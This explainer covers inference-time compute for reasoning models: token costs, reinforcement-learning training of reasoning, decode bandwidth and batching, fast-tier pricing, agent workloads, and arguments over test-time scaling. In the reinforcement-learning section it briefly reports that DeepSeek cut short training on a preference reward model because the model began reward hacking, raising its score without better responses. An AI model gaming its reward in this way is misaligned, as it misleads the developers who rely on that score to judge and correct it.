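# Inference-time compute and reasoning models: what longer thinking and faster token generation mean for AI capability trends

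## How reasoning models spend computation on an answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Earlier chatbots' performance depended almost entirely on the computation used to train them. A reasoning model's performance also depends much on inference compute (or test-time compute), the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. A developer can raise the model's score on a hard mathematics exam by letting it write more, without changing the model. According to Raschka's (2026) overview for practitioners, *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, every major provider of language models now relies on some version of this technique. People disagree about what it means for the pace of AI progress, and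 their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how much computation an answer takes.

### What a token costs

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of one, but it can also be a number or a punctuation mark. To produce each token, the model processes the text so far using its parameters (numerical weights set during training), picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A standard model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one, so the obvious way to put more computation into a problem is to generate more tokens.

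The usual estimate, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out, is two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Many current models route each token through only a part of the network, and for those only the active parameters count. On top of this comes attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting electrocardiograms that happens to give the accounting in full, has a formula for generating n tokens after a prompt of T tokens. Without a small term for choosing from the vocabulary, it reads:

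2 × P × n + 4 × L × d × (nT + n(n − 1)/2)

Here P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and d the width of each layer. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the answer. The second contains n squared because each token in the answer attends to all the answer tokens before it as well as to the prompt.

The squared term hardly matters for short answers. Llama 3 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. By this formula, ignoring the prompt, attention adds about 0.25% to the arithmetic of a 500-token answer and about 25% to that of a 50,000-token answer. Once the text reaches about 98,000 tokens, each new token requires as much arithmetic for attention as for the parameters. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that when the same model reads a million tokens, it performs 8.1 × 10¹⁷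 operations for the parameters and five times as many, 4.1 × 10¹⁸, for attention.

That is why developers have been redesigning attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model family that compresses the stored record of earlier text. With a million tokens of context, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, although it has more active parameters.

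V4-Pro is also a useful example because DeepSeek publishes its size and price. It has 49 billion active parameters, so it performs about 98 billion operations per token, not counting attention. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists output at $3.96 per million tokens in peak hours and half that at other times.

| Length of answer | Operations for the parameters | Price at peak | Price off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
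| 500 tokens | 4.9 × 10¹³ | $0.002 | $0.001 |
| 50,000 tokens | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | $0.20 | $0.10 |

The table leaves out attention and the charge for reading the question, and it assumes that the version now on sale is the same size as the preview version in the technical report. Five hundred tokens is a few paragraphs, while 50,000 is the length of a short novel, most of which the user may never look at. The price per token is flat, so the longer answer costs the customer exactly 100 times as much, even though the number of operations rises by somewhat more than that. Twenty cents is very little for one hard question, but a company that asks a million of them would pay about $200,000. Smaller models are cheaper. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists a model with 6.5 billion active parameters at $0.60 per million output tokens, or three cents for the same 50,000.

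### From a way of prompting to an effort setting

Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. In 2022 researchers found that models did better at multi-step problems if the prompt contained a few worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step". Others soon had a model answer the same question several times and took the most common answer. Developers also trained models on worked solutions written by people, but this required people to write the solutions and tied the models to human ways of solving problems.

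OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve its chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general-purpose model, on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking, though people disagree about how steeply. OpenAI did not publish its training recipe, and it showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text.

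In January 2025, DeepSeek described its method for training reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the resulting models to the public. Since then, developers have begun letting customers set the amount of reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 models have three modes, which are no thinking, high and maximum. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different penalties for length and different limits on how much text they could hold, then merged them into one model by distillation, which means training a model to match the outputs of others. The maximum mode also inserts an instruction that demands complete thoroughness. Mistral AI, a French developer, used to sell a separate reasoning model called Magistral. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), Magistral's abilities are now part of a general model with configurable reasoning effort. A single score therefore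 describes such a model less well than a capability curve, which plots performance against inference compute.

### How reinforcement learning produces longer reasoning

The clearest case is R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. DeepSeek started from a base model that had learned to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, the training repeats a short cycle:

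1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a definite result or a programming task with test cases.
2. It generates 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, each of up to 32,768 tokens.
3. A program scores every attempt. A correct final answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. Nothing scores the quality of the reasoning.
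4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less so, with limits on how far one step may move the model.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 are correct. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail or all succeed, the model has no difference to learn from, so the method needs questions that the model solves some but not all of the time.

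DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and several attempts at each question, for more than five million attempts in total. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also lengthened steadily, from hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning, although no reward depended on length. This is probably because attempts in which the model checked a step or tried a second method were longer and more often right. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

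Rewarding length directly does not seem to work. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports trying this on a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The responses grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. The model was small and had already gone through instruction training, so the result may not carry over to large models. It is still consistent with the mechanism above, in which extra tokens help when they contain useful work.

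The reliance on checkable answers is a limitation. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which responses people would prefer and used its score as the reward. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training with it led to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the responses do not improve.

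### Longer attempts, more attempts, search and agents

Writing a longer chain of thought is only one way to use inference compute. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to treating the compute budget as a single quantity, because the methods that use it need different resources and fail in different ways.

Serial scaling lengthens a single attempt at a problem. It needs no extra components, but the user waits longer because each token depends on the ones before it. If the model misinterprets the problem at the start, it also has to detect the mistake itself.

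Parallel scaling runs several complete attempts and then combines them or chooses among them. Because the attempts can run side by side, adding more barely increases the wait, but the cost rises with their number. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with a single attempt, 83% when OpenAI took a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and accuracy on the biology questions fell slightly.

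A reliable checker helps much more. OpenAI ran a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose which programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without a selection procedure, because the contest's own grader identified the successful programs. Few tasks outside contests have a grader that allows 10,000 attempts. Hariri and colleagues point out that when the checker is imperfect, more attempts also produce more wrong answers that it accepts.

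In a search over partial solutions, the system scores unfinished lines of reasoning, extends the promising ones and drops the rest, much as a chess program prunes moves. This can save the computation needed to finish hopeless attempts, provided there is a way to judge unfinished reasoning.

Agents spend computation over many turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that calls the model, runs its tool calls and feeds back the results until the task is done. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies tool use as another form of test-time scaling, separate from methods that change the model itself during use.

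For agents, the distinction between output tokens and total tokens matters. Output tokens are those the model generates, including its reasoning. Total tokens also include everything the model reads, and an agent rereads its whole history at each call. An agent that makes 100 calls with an average history of 100,000 tokens reads ten million tokens. At DeepSeek's peak prices for V4-Pro, that costs $0.44 if the stored results of earlier processing are still available and $13.20 if they are not.

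The laboratories directly sell mostly longer attempts and the means to build agents. DeepSeek offers thinking and non-thinking modes, with tool calls. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a single model for instructions, reasoning and agent work, with built-in tools, at $2.10 per million output tokens. Neither company lists voting or search over partial solutions as a feature of these models. A customer can still take a vote by sending the same question 64 times and counting the answers, but must pay for all 64 responses.

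### Training compute and inference compute

Training takes more computation per token than inference does. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for code, derives the standard figure of six operations per parameter per token, with two to process the text, as in inference, and about four to work out how each parameter should change. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek did this computation once for all users of the model.

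The same number of operations would generate about 99 trillion tokens, or two billion answers of 50,000 tokens. A service with ten million users who each ask five questions a day would match that training computation in about 40 days if each answer took 50,000 tokens, or in nearly eleven years if each took 500. This comparison is crude because it omits attention, reinforcement learning and failed experiments, and ignores that chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. But it shows how longer reasoning can turn inference from a minor use of computation into the main one.

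Better training improves the answers every user gets for the same length of reasoning, while the gains from longer reasoning take extra computation on every question and reach only the users who pay for it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts, and developers can train a new model on what an older one worked out through long reasoning.

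### Two measures of capability

One of the two main measures used in arguments about the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes.

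A composite capability index puts many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. A statistical model assigns a difficulty to each benchmark and an ability to each AI system, using the values that best reproduce the observed scores. This allows comparisons between systems that never took the same tests, and across years even after older tests have become too easy to be informative.

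Both measures give each system one number, but a reasoning model's performance depends on how many tokens it may use. A rising trend could therefore come from better models, larger token budgets, or both, and any forecast depends on how much each contributes. Inference-time compute might be a second source of continuing progress alongside training, or it might offer a limited set of gains that developers have been using up since 2024 and will find expensive to replace. Bills may also be growing mainly because people now give the models longer tasks. It is unclear whether the shift to reasoning makes capability grow faster, makes it grow more slowly once the easy gains are gone, or leaves the pace about the same at greater expense.

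## What sets the speed at which a model generates tokens

A 50,000-token answer takes nearly 17 minutes to generate at 50 tokens per second, and 67 seconds at 750. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering one model at roughly these two speeds. Generation speed is the number of output tokens per second within one stream, which is what a single user or agent experiences. Throughput is the total over all the streams that a set of chips serves at once, and it is what a provider earns money on. Raising one usually lowers the other, mostly because of how chips read their memory.

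### Prefill and decode

A chip stores a model's parameters, or weights, in memory and must move them to its arithmetic units every time it uses them. Moving them takes the same time whether the chip then applies them to one token or to thousands.

When a request arrives, the model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, a stage called prefill. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens to find that token and draw information from it. It stores these lists in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, the chips can use each weight they load for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than loading the weights.

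Decode is the stage that writes the answer. For every new token:

1. The chips read the weights that the token needs, one layer after another.
2. They read the KV cache for all the text so far.
3. The model computes the next token, and the cache grows by one entry.
4. The cycle starts again for the next token, which depends on this one.

Each full read of the active weights yields one token per stream. Suppose a model has 40 GB of active weights, and the chips that hold it can read memory at a combined 64 TB per second. Reading the weights once takes 0.625 milliseconds, so a single stream cannot exceed 1,600 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. Eight of Nvidia's GB200 chips have about this much memory bandwidth, and together they can perform 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. At 4 bits each, 40 GB holds 80 billion weights, which require 160 billion operations per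 token. Generating 1,600 tokens per second therefore takes 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which keeps the arithmetic units busy about 0.3% of the time.

Providers use the idle units by batching, which means serving many streams with each reading of the weights. The streams share the weights, but each has its own KV cache. If every cache takes 0.5 GB, then with 80 streams the chips read 40 GB of weights and 40 GB of cache per step. Each stream slows to 800 tokens per second, while total throughput rises about fortyfold to 64,000. With 400 streams, each gets 267 tokens per second and the total is about 107,000. Adding streams can never raise the total past 128,000 in this example, because near that limit the chips spend almost all their time reading the separate caches.

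### A current model on current chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the specifications needed to repeat this calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The rack reads memory at 576 TB per second. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, so only 32 billion of its trillion weights are active for each token. At half a byte per weight, all the weights take up 500 GB and the active ones take up 16 GB.

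With a single stream, the chips read only those 16 GB per token. But different tokens in a batch use different experts, so by about 100 streams the chips read nearly the whole model at every step. The table covers only decode and assumes about 8,500 tokens of context per stream, which take up roughly 0.27 GB of KV cache.

| Streams | Data read per step | Speed per stream, bandwidth limit only | Throughput, bandwidth limit only | Speed per stream, with losses | Throughput, with losses |
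|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 35,000 | 35,000 | 196 | 196 |
| 100 | 527 GB | 1,090 | 109,000 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 870 | 731 GB | 790 | 690,000 | 108 | 94,000 |

The last two columns use corrections that Epoch AI fitted to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The theoretical model had overestimated performance in such tests by a factor of five on average. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, and each token took a further fixed 5 milliseconds for communication between chips, scheduling and similar overheads. That delay alone limits a stream to 200 tokens per second if each step yields one token, so it limits a lone stream on a large rack far more than bandwidth does.

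These columns are rough, because one set of corrections is applied to many different set-ups and most of the tests used fewer chips than a full rack. But the economic conclusion would hold even if the errors were large. Going from 1 stream to 870 cuts each user's speed by less than half and multiplies the number of tokens the provider can sell by about 480. Epoch AI's estimate for the rack is higher, at 400,000 output tokens per second, because it includes speculative decoding (explained below) and the bigger batches that a fixed delay favours.

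At least for this model, adding streams during decode does not make computing time catch up with memory time, because each stream adds more time for reading its cache than for computing. Providers therefore use the spare computing capacity to process pieces of other users' prompts while the rack waits for memory, a technique called chunked prefill. Epoch AI calculates that, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, the computing time for prompts and decode together overtakes memory time at about 870 streams. Beyond that, a bigger batch only slows generation for every user.

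Longer contexts increase both the memory reads and the arithmetic. A stream with 128,000 tokens of context has a cache of about 4 GB in Kimi's format, so with 125 such streams the chips read as much cache as weights. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt length, which lowers the crossover from 870 streams to 130 at 25,000 tokens. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce about one-fortieth as many output tokens with 128,000-token prompts as with 8,000-token ones. That estimate assumes a single question and answer, with the entire prompt processed from scratch. Agents mostly avoid reprocessing, so the drop in output should be smaller for them, provided the chips still have the cache.

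### Ways to go faster

The simplest way to speed up a stream is to run fewer others alongside it. If the provider already runs more streams than the hardware's arithmetic can keep up with, removing some adds almost nothing to the cost per token. Below that point, the cost per token rises quickly. In the table, going from 870 streams to 100 makes each one about 15% faster but cuts total throughput by 87%, so each token's share of the rack's cost is much larger.

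Spreading the model over more chips adds bandwidth, because each chip reads only its own share of the weights. But the chips must exchange partial results at every layer before any can continue. In a post on how it serves OpenAI's models, Cerebras (2026) argues that each extra chip increases the overhead of this exchange while leaving less work to divide, until adding chips makes the model slower. Cerebras has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to conventional chips, but the fixed delay in Epoch AI's fit is also evidence for it.

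Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the amount of data that must be read at each step. If Kimi K2.6 used one byte per weight instead of half a byte, it would take up 1,000 GB, and reading the weights for a large batch would take twice as long at each step. Using fewer bits also introduces rounding error, which can make answers worse if the developer uses too few or has not trained the model for low precision.

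Speculative decoding lets a model generate several tokens each time it reads its weights. A small draft model, which is fast because it has few weights to read, proposes the next few tokens. The large model then processes all the proposals in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and keeps them up to the first one that differs from its own choice. Many developers now add modules to the large model itself to propose tokens. According to Epoch AI, the best implementations triple decode throughput at a given batch size but speed up a whole request only 1.6 to 2 times, because prefill gets no faster. The method also wastes arithmetic on rejected proposals. This hardly matters when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but in a very large batch it can cancel the gain, so speculative decoding is particularly suited to fast services with small batches.

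Speculative decoding also has to work with the rest of the serving software. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that does not fit on a single server of Nvidia B200 chips. One way to split the model is by layers, but until recently the open-source serving program vLLM could not combine that with speculative decoding, so B200 chips performed badly on it.

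Other methods shrink the KV cache or read less of it. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed vector for each token instead of full keys and values. Computing attention directly on these vectors takes three to four times as much arithmetic, which is worthwhile when arithmetic is plentiful and bandwidth is scarce. DeepSeek's compressed attention has the same purpose. In sparse attention, the model reads only the parts of the cache that are picked as relevant by a selection step that takes little compute. In some of its layers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B replaces the growing cache with a record of constant size. A developer has to choose these designs before or during training, and a model that skips or condenses earlier text can miss a detail it later needs.

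Cerebras changes the hardware instead. Its WSE-3 is a single chip made from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory spread across 900,000 cores. The memory delivers 21 PB per second, about 36 times the bandwidth of the 72-chip Nvidia rack. But the rack holds 13.4 TB, about 300 times as much as one wafer. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need at least 12 wafers for its weights, before any KV cache. Cerebras splits a large model by layers, so each wafer keeps its layers in place and passes only the intermediate result for the current token to the next wafer. This removes much of the communication within layers.

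A wafer's memory bandwidth is high enough to supply Kimi's 16 GB of active weights more than a million times per second. Cerebras advertises speeds of hundreds or low thousands of tokens per second for large models, so something else must limit the speed, probably the need to pass through all the layers and wafers in sequence. In September 2026, Cerebras and the startup Gimlet Labs announced a cloud service that would divide each request into phases and send each phase to whichever hardware suits it, GPUs or wafers. Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud* gives a target speed, not a measured one, of up to 3,000 tokens per second for the service.

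Diffusion language models can produce many tokens each time they read the weights, instead of one. They start with a stretch of blank or scrambled positions and fill in many of them at each pass, refining the text over several passes. Using fewer passes is faster but leaves more tokens that do not fit together. The usual KV cache also works less well, because the computation for tokens already in place may depend on later ones. A provider has to train a different model to use this method, whereas the fast services that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell run the same models as their standard services.

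### Speeds and prices in late 2026

The largest models run at similar speeds on standard service. Epoch AI's spot checks in May 2026 found 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7, 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 35 for Kimi K2.6 on Moonshot's own service. These speeds vary a good deal over time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September, Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 47 tokens per second and a delay of 3.4 seconds. Vercel passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, so its reading is at least independent of OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

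OpenAI and Anthropic each sell a moderately faster tier, and the two offers look similar. OpenAI's prices are from August 2026 and Anthropic's from November.

| Model in fast mode | Speed offered | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | above 50 tokens per second | $12.50 | $75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 2.5 times standard, above 80 tokens per second | $8 | $40 |
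| Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 2.5 times standard | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 2.5 times standard | $16 | $80 |

The minimum speeds are the 99% levels in the service guarantee that OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* sets out. In the same price list, long contexts double the input price and raise the output price by half for GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode, as one would expect if they take up more memory and bandwidth per stream. Anthropic instead charges a flat rate up to a million tokens.

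Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the service as the same model in a faster configuration but does not specify the configuration. Smaller batches would explain both the higher price and the separate limit on each customer's usage. When Anthropic launched the service in February 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6, six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). Fast mode on Opus 5.5 costs a little over a quarter of that. Part of the drop may come from changes in the model, whose size Anthropic does not disclose, so the drop does not show that speed itself has become four times cheaper to supply.

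OpenAI has also gone well beyond a factor of 2.5. Its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 output tokens per second, or up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI offered this only to select customers in a limited preview, and the announcement gives no price. Cerebras says the weights, precision and reasoning settings are the same as on OpenAI's standard service.

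The next such service, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rather than wafers. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), published on Nvidia's blog on October 1, 2026, reports that it runs at up to eight times Astra's standard speed. If Vercel's figure of 47 tokens per second is typical of the standard speed, Ultrafast generates up to about 375 tokens per second. At that rate, a token would take less than 3 milliseconds on average, which is shorter than the 5-millisecond delay in Epoch AI's fit, so OpenAI must have reduced the delay, produced several tokens per step, or both. OpenAI credits its own models with helping to optimise the inference software. Unlike the Cerebras preview, Ultrafast was open to OpenAI's API customers immediately. The speeds given for both services are maximums reported by companies with a commercial interest,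 and neither has been independently measured yet.

### Why agents load the hardware differently

Agents usually send a model long inputs and get short outputs, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a single question sends a short prompt and gets a fairly long answer. To build their benchmark, Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 anonymised sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on other models and many kinds of chip. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens. The sessions come from a single company, so the exact numbers may not be typical, but one would expect long inputs and short outputs because an agent rereads its whole history at each call and often writes only a short command.

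Almost all of that input is text the model has already processed. If the KV cache for that text is still available, the chips can skip most of the prefill, and in these workloads the cache can cover over 95% of the input. The main difficulty is storing the cache. In Kimi K2.6's format, 88,000 tokens of context take up about 2.7 GB, ten times as much as in the table above, and the provider has to store that while the agent waits for a test to finish or a web page to load. This makes memory capacity nearly as important as bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, and in the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro it had room for the caches of 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million on the B200. The gain exceeds 50% because the weights take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions running, the B300 chips had 91% of the input cached in their own memory. The B200 chips, with 196 sessions,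 had 73% cached in their own memory and nearly 20% in the slower memory of the host computer.

Moving caches to slower memory usually takes less time than recomputing them. A change to vLLM made this possible for DeepSeek V4's mixed attention design and raised output throughput by 82% over recomputing.

The cache also has to be on the chips that handle the request. Some configurations divide it among groups of chips, and a request sent to the wrong group has to have its whole input processed again. In one test with the model MiniMax M3, the system reused the cache for 28.8% of the input when 96% should have been possible. Sub-agents, which an agent starts for short side tasks, reduce reuse further. They arrive in bursts with fresh contexts that need a full prefill, and they can push the main agent's cache out of memory.

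Prefill can also delay decode for other users on the same chips. Quilici and colleagues report that, in one heavily loaded test, forcing the system to alternate between prefill and decode raised output throughput by 141%. It nearly eliminated the longest pauses between tokens, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Either wait would be too long for most people in a live session but could be acceptable for an agent working overnight.

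For an agent that writes a few hundred tokens at a time, the wait for the first token can matter more than the speed of those that follow. Quilici and colleagues propose measuring effective speed by dividing a request's output tokens by its total time, including that wait. If a 413-token reply begins after 5 seconds, about the longest wait they expect on most production systems, raising generation speed from 100 to 750 tokens per second increases effective speed only from 45 to 74. If the reply begins after half a second, the same change increases it from 89 to 393.

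Anthropic says its fast mode increases output speed but does not reduce the time to the first token. Switching to it mid-task can be expensive because the fast and standard services keep separate caches. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code warns that the user then pays the full input price for the entire conversation so far. With 200,000 tokens of history on Opus 5.5, that input costs $1.60. The guide recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

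Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished a sample of professional work, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, 6.9 times as fast. Here too, the gains were smaller than the increase in generation speed. If generation was 14 times faster, it must have taken up about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks. The other 12%, which would include tool calls and waiting for first tokens, then makes up nearly two-thirds of the new, shorter total.

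## The view that longer thinking will keep raising capability

The most optimistic view of the shift to reasoning models is that nobody knows how much the current ones can do, because nobody has let them think for long enough. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues this in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, an essay he published in June 2026, and in a talk of the same title at ICML, a machine-learning conference. If he is right, using more compute on each task could raise capability substantially, in addition to any gains from better training.

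### An unknown ceiling

Brown's argument has four steps:

1. A model's performance on hard tasks rises with the number of tokens it may use.
2. Performance is still rising at the largest budgets that testers can afford, so any plateau lies beyond them.
3. Stronger models gain more from each increase in the budget.
4. A benchmark score therefore shows what a model did at one budget, and the ceiling of current models is unknown.

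Inference budgets have grown. Brown's *RL for LLMs* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Stanford, notes that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent. OpenAI's o1 then worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Agent systems now run for days or weeks. A week is about 100,000 times as long as a few seconds. Each of these systems used a different model, though, so the sequence does not show how one model's capability changes with longer thinking. Some of the progress came from better training, and long agent runs include time spent waiting for tools.

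The claim that stronger models gain more from extra tokens matters most for forecasts. Suppose each doubling of the token budget adds two points to an older model's score and three to a newer one's. If the newer model leads by five points at 100,000 tokens, it will lead by nearly twelve at ten million. Tests at small budgets would then understate how much each generation improves on the last.

Brown compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, at equal token budgets, so any gap between them has to come from how well each model uses its tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-5.5 costs $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. It is therefore better value only where its lead at equal tokens exceeds what GPT-5.4 would gain from twice the tokens. GPT-5.5 is also the first public release built on a new and larger pre-training run, so its lead cannot be attributed to inference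 compute alone. This is consistent with Brown's argument, which treats training and inference as complements, but it means that his case for longer thinking partly relies on training continuing to improve.

Anyone who expects large further gains needs a reason beyond the fact that the ceiling is unknown. A curve that is still rising at the last measured point might keep rising through several more tenfold increases in budget, or it might flatten just after that point. Brown makes a similar point about very long runs in his own slides: the only way to know for sure what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month.

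### Precedents from games

One reason for this view is the history of game-playing programs. In 2015 Claudico, a poker program from Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University, lost an 80,000-hand match against four top professionals. Shurui Liu's notes on the Stanford lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, describe how planning during play later brought large gains in poker and Go. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played at a superhuman level with search but not with its trained network alone.

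Games are a favourable case, however, because a Go program can work out exactly what position a move leads to, and the rules settle who has won. A language model weighing up a business plan has neither advantage. The precedent carries over best to mathematics and programming, where a machine can check a proof or run a test.

A different argument, made in Snell's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), is that performance on the hardest reasoning tasks improves far too slowly with pre-training alone to become reasonable at a practical scale. This is a reason to try inference compute, but it does not show how much inference compute can improve performance.

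Some ways of using inference-time compute work better than others. One of Brown's examples is Minerva, a 2022 Google model that scored 33.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems when it answered each once, and 50.3% when the final answer was chosen by a vote among many attempts. The gain from voting leveled off before 100 samples. Brown thinks parallel methods generally use compute less efficiently than a longer chain of thought.

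The time it takes to generate tokens limits how long a chain can be. At 50 tokens per second, a single stream produces about 4.3 million tokens a day, and even at 750 it produces only 65 million. Brown therefore expects the largest budgets to go to many agents working together. In his slides, he forecasts billions of persistent agents that specialise and share knowledge as people do. This forecast rests on an analogy with human civilisation and has much less evidence behind it than his claim about single models.

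### Why a longer chain can solve harder problems

There is also a theoretical reason to expect gains from writing more. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 126 in Llama 3 405B. The model can do a huge number of calculations in parallel within a layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. If Llama 3 405B answers immediately, it can therefore do only about 126 layers' worth of sequential work, however hard the question is.

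Writing a token gets around this limit because the model then starts again at the first layer and can use the intermediate result. A chain of 50,000 tokens allows up to 6.3 million sequential layers of computation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Their theorem concerns Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that compute an answer from a string of zeros and ones. Suppose circuits with T(n) gates solve a problem for inputs of length n, where T(n) is a polynomial such as n² or n³. Then a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the same problem if it first writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to T(n).

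The proof constructs a model that computes one gate of a circuit with each token it writes. The model's positional encoding stores what the next gate is and which earlier values it takes. Attention fetches those values, the rest of the layer applies the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token. For example, to compute "(NOT the first input) AND the second" on inputs 0 and 1, the model first writes 1 for the NOT gate. It then reads that 1 together with the second input and writes 1 for the AND gate.

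The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same for all input lengths, and so does the number of bits in each stored number.
- The width of the model grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that it can tell positions apart.
- The parameters may be different for each input length. The theorem promises a suitable transformer for every length, and not one that handles them all.

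Extra tokens let a model record intermediate results. For example, given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, a model using a chain of thought can write down the arrangement after each instruction. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision cannot give the correct final arrangement for every list once the lists are long enough. The same limit holds when precision can grow with the logarithm of the list's length, provided that a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

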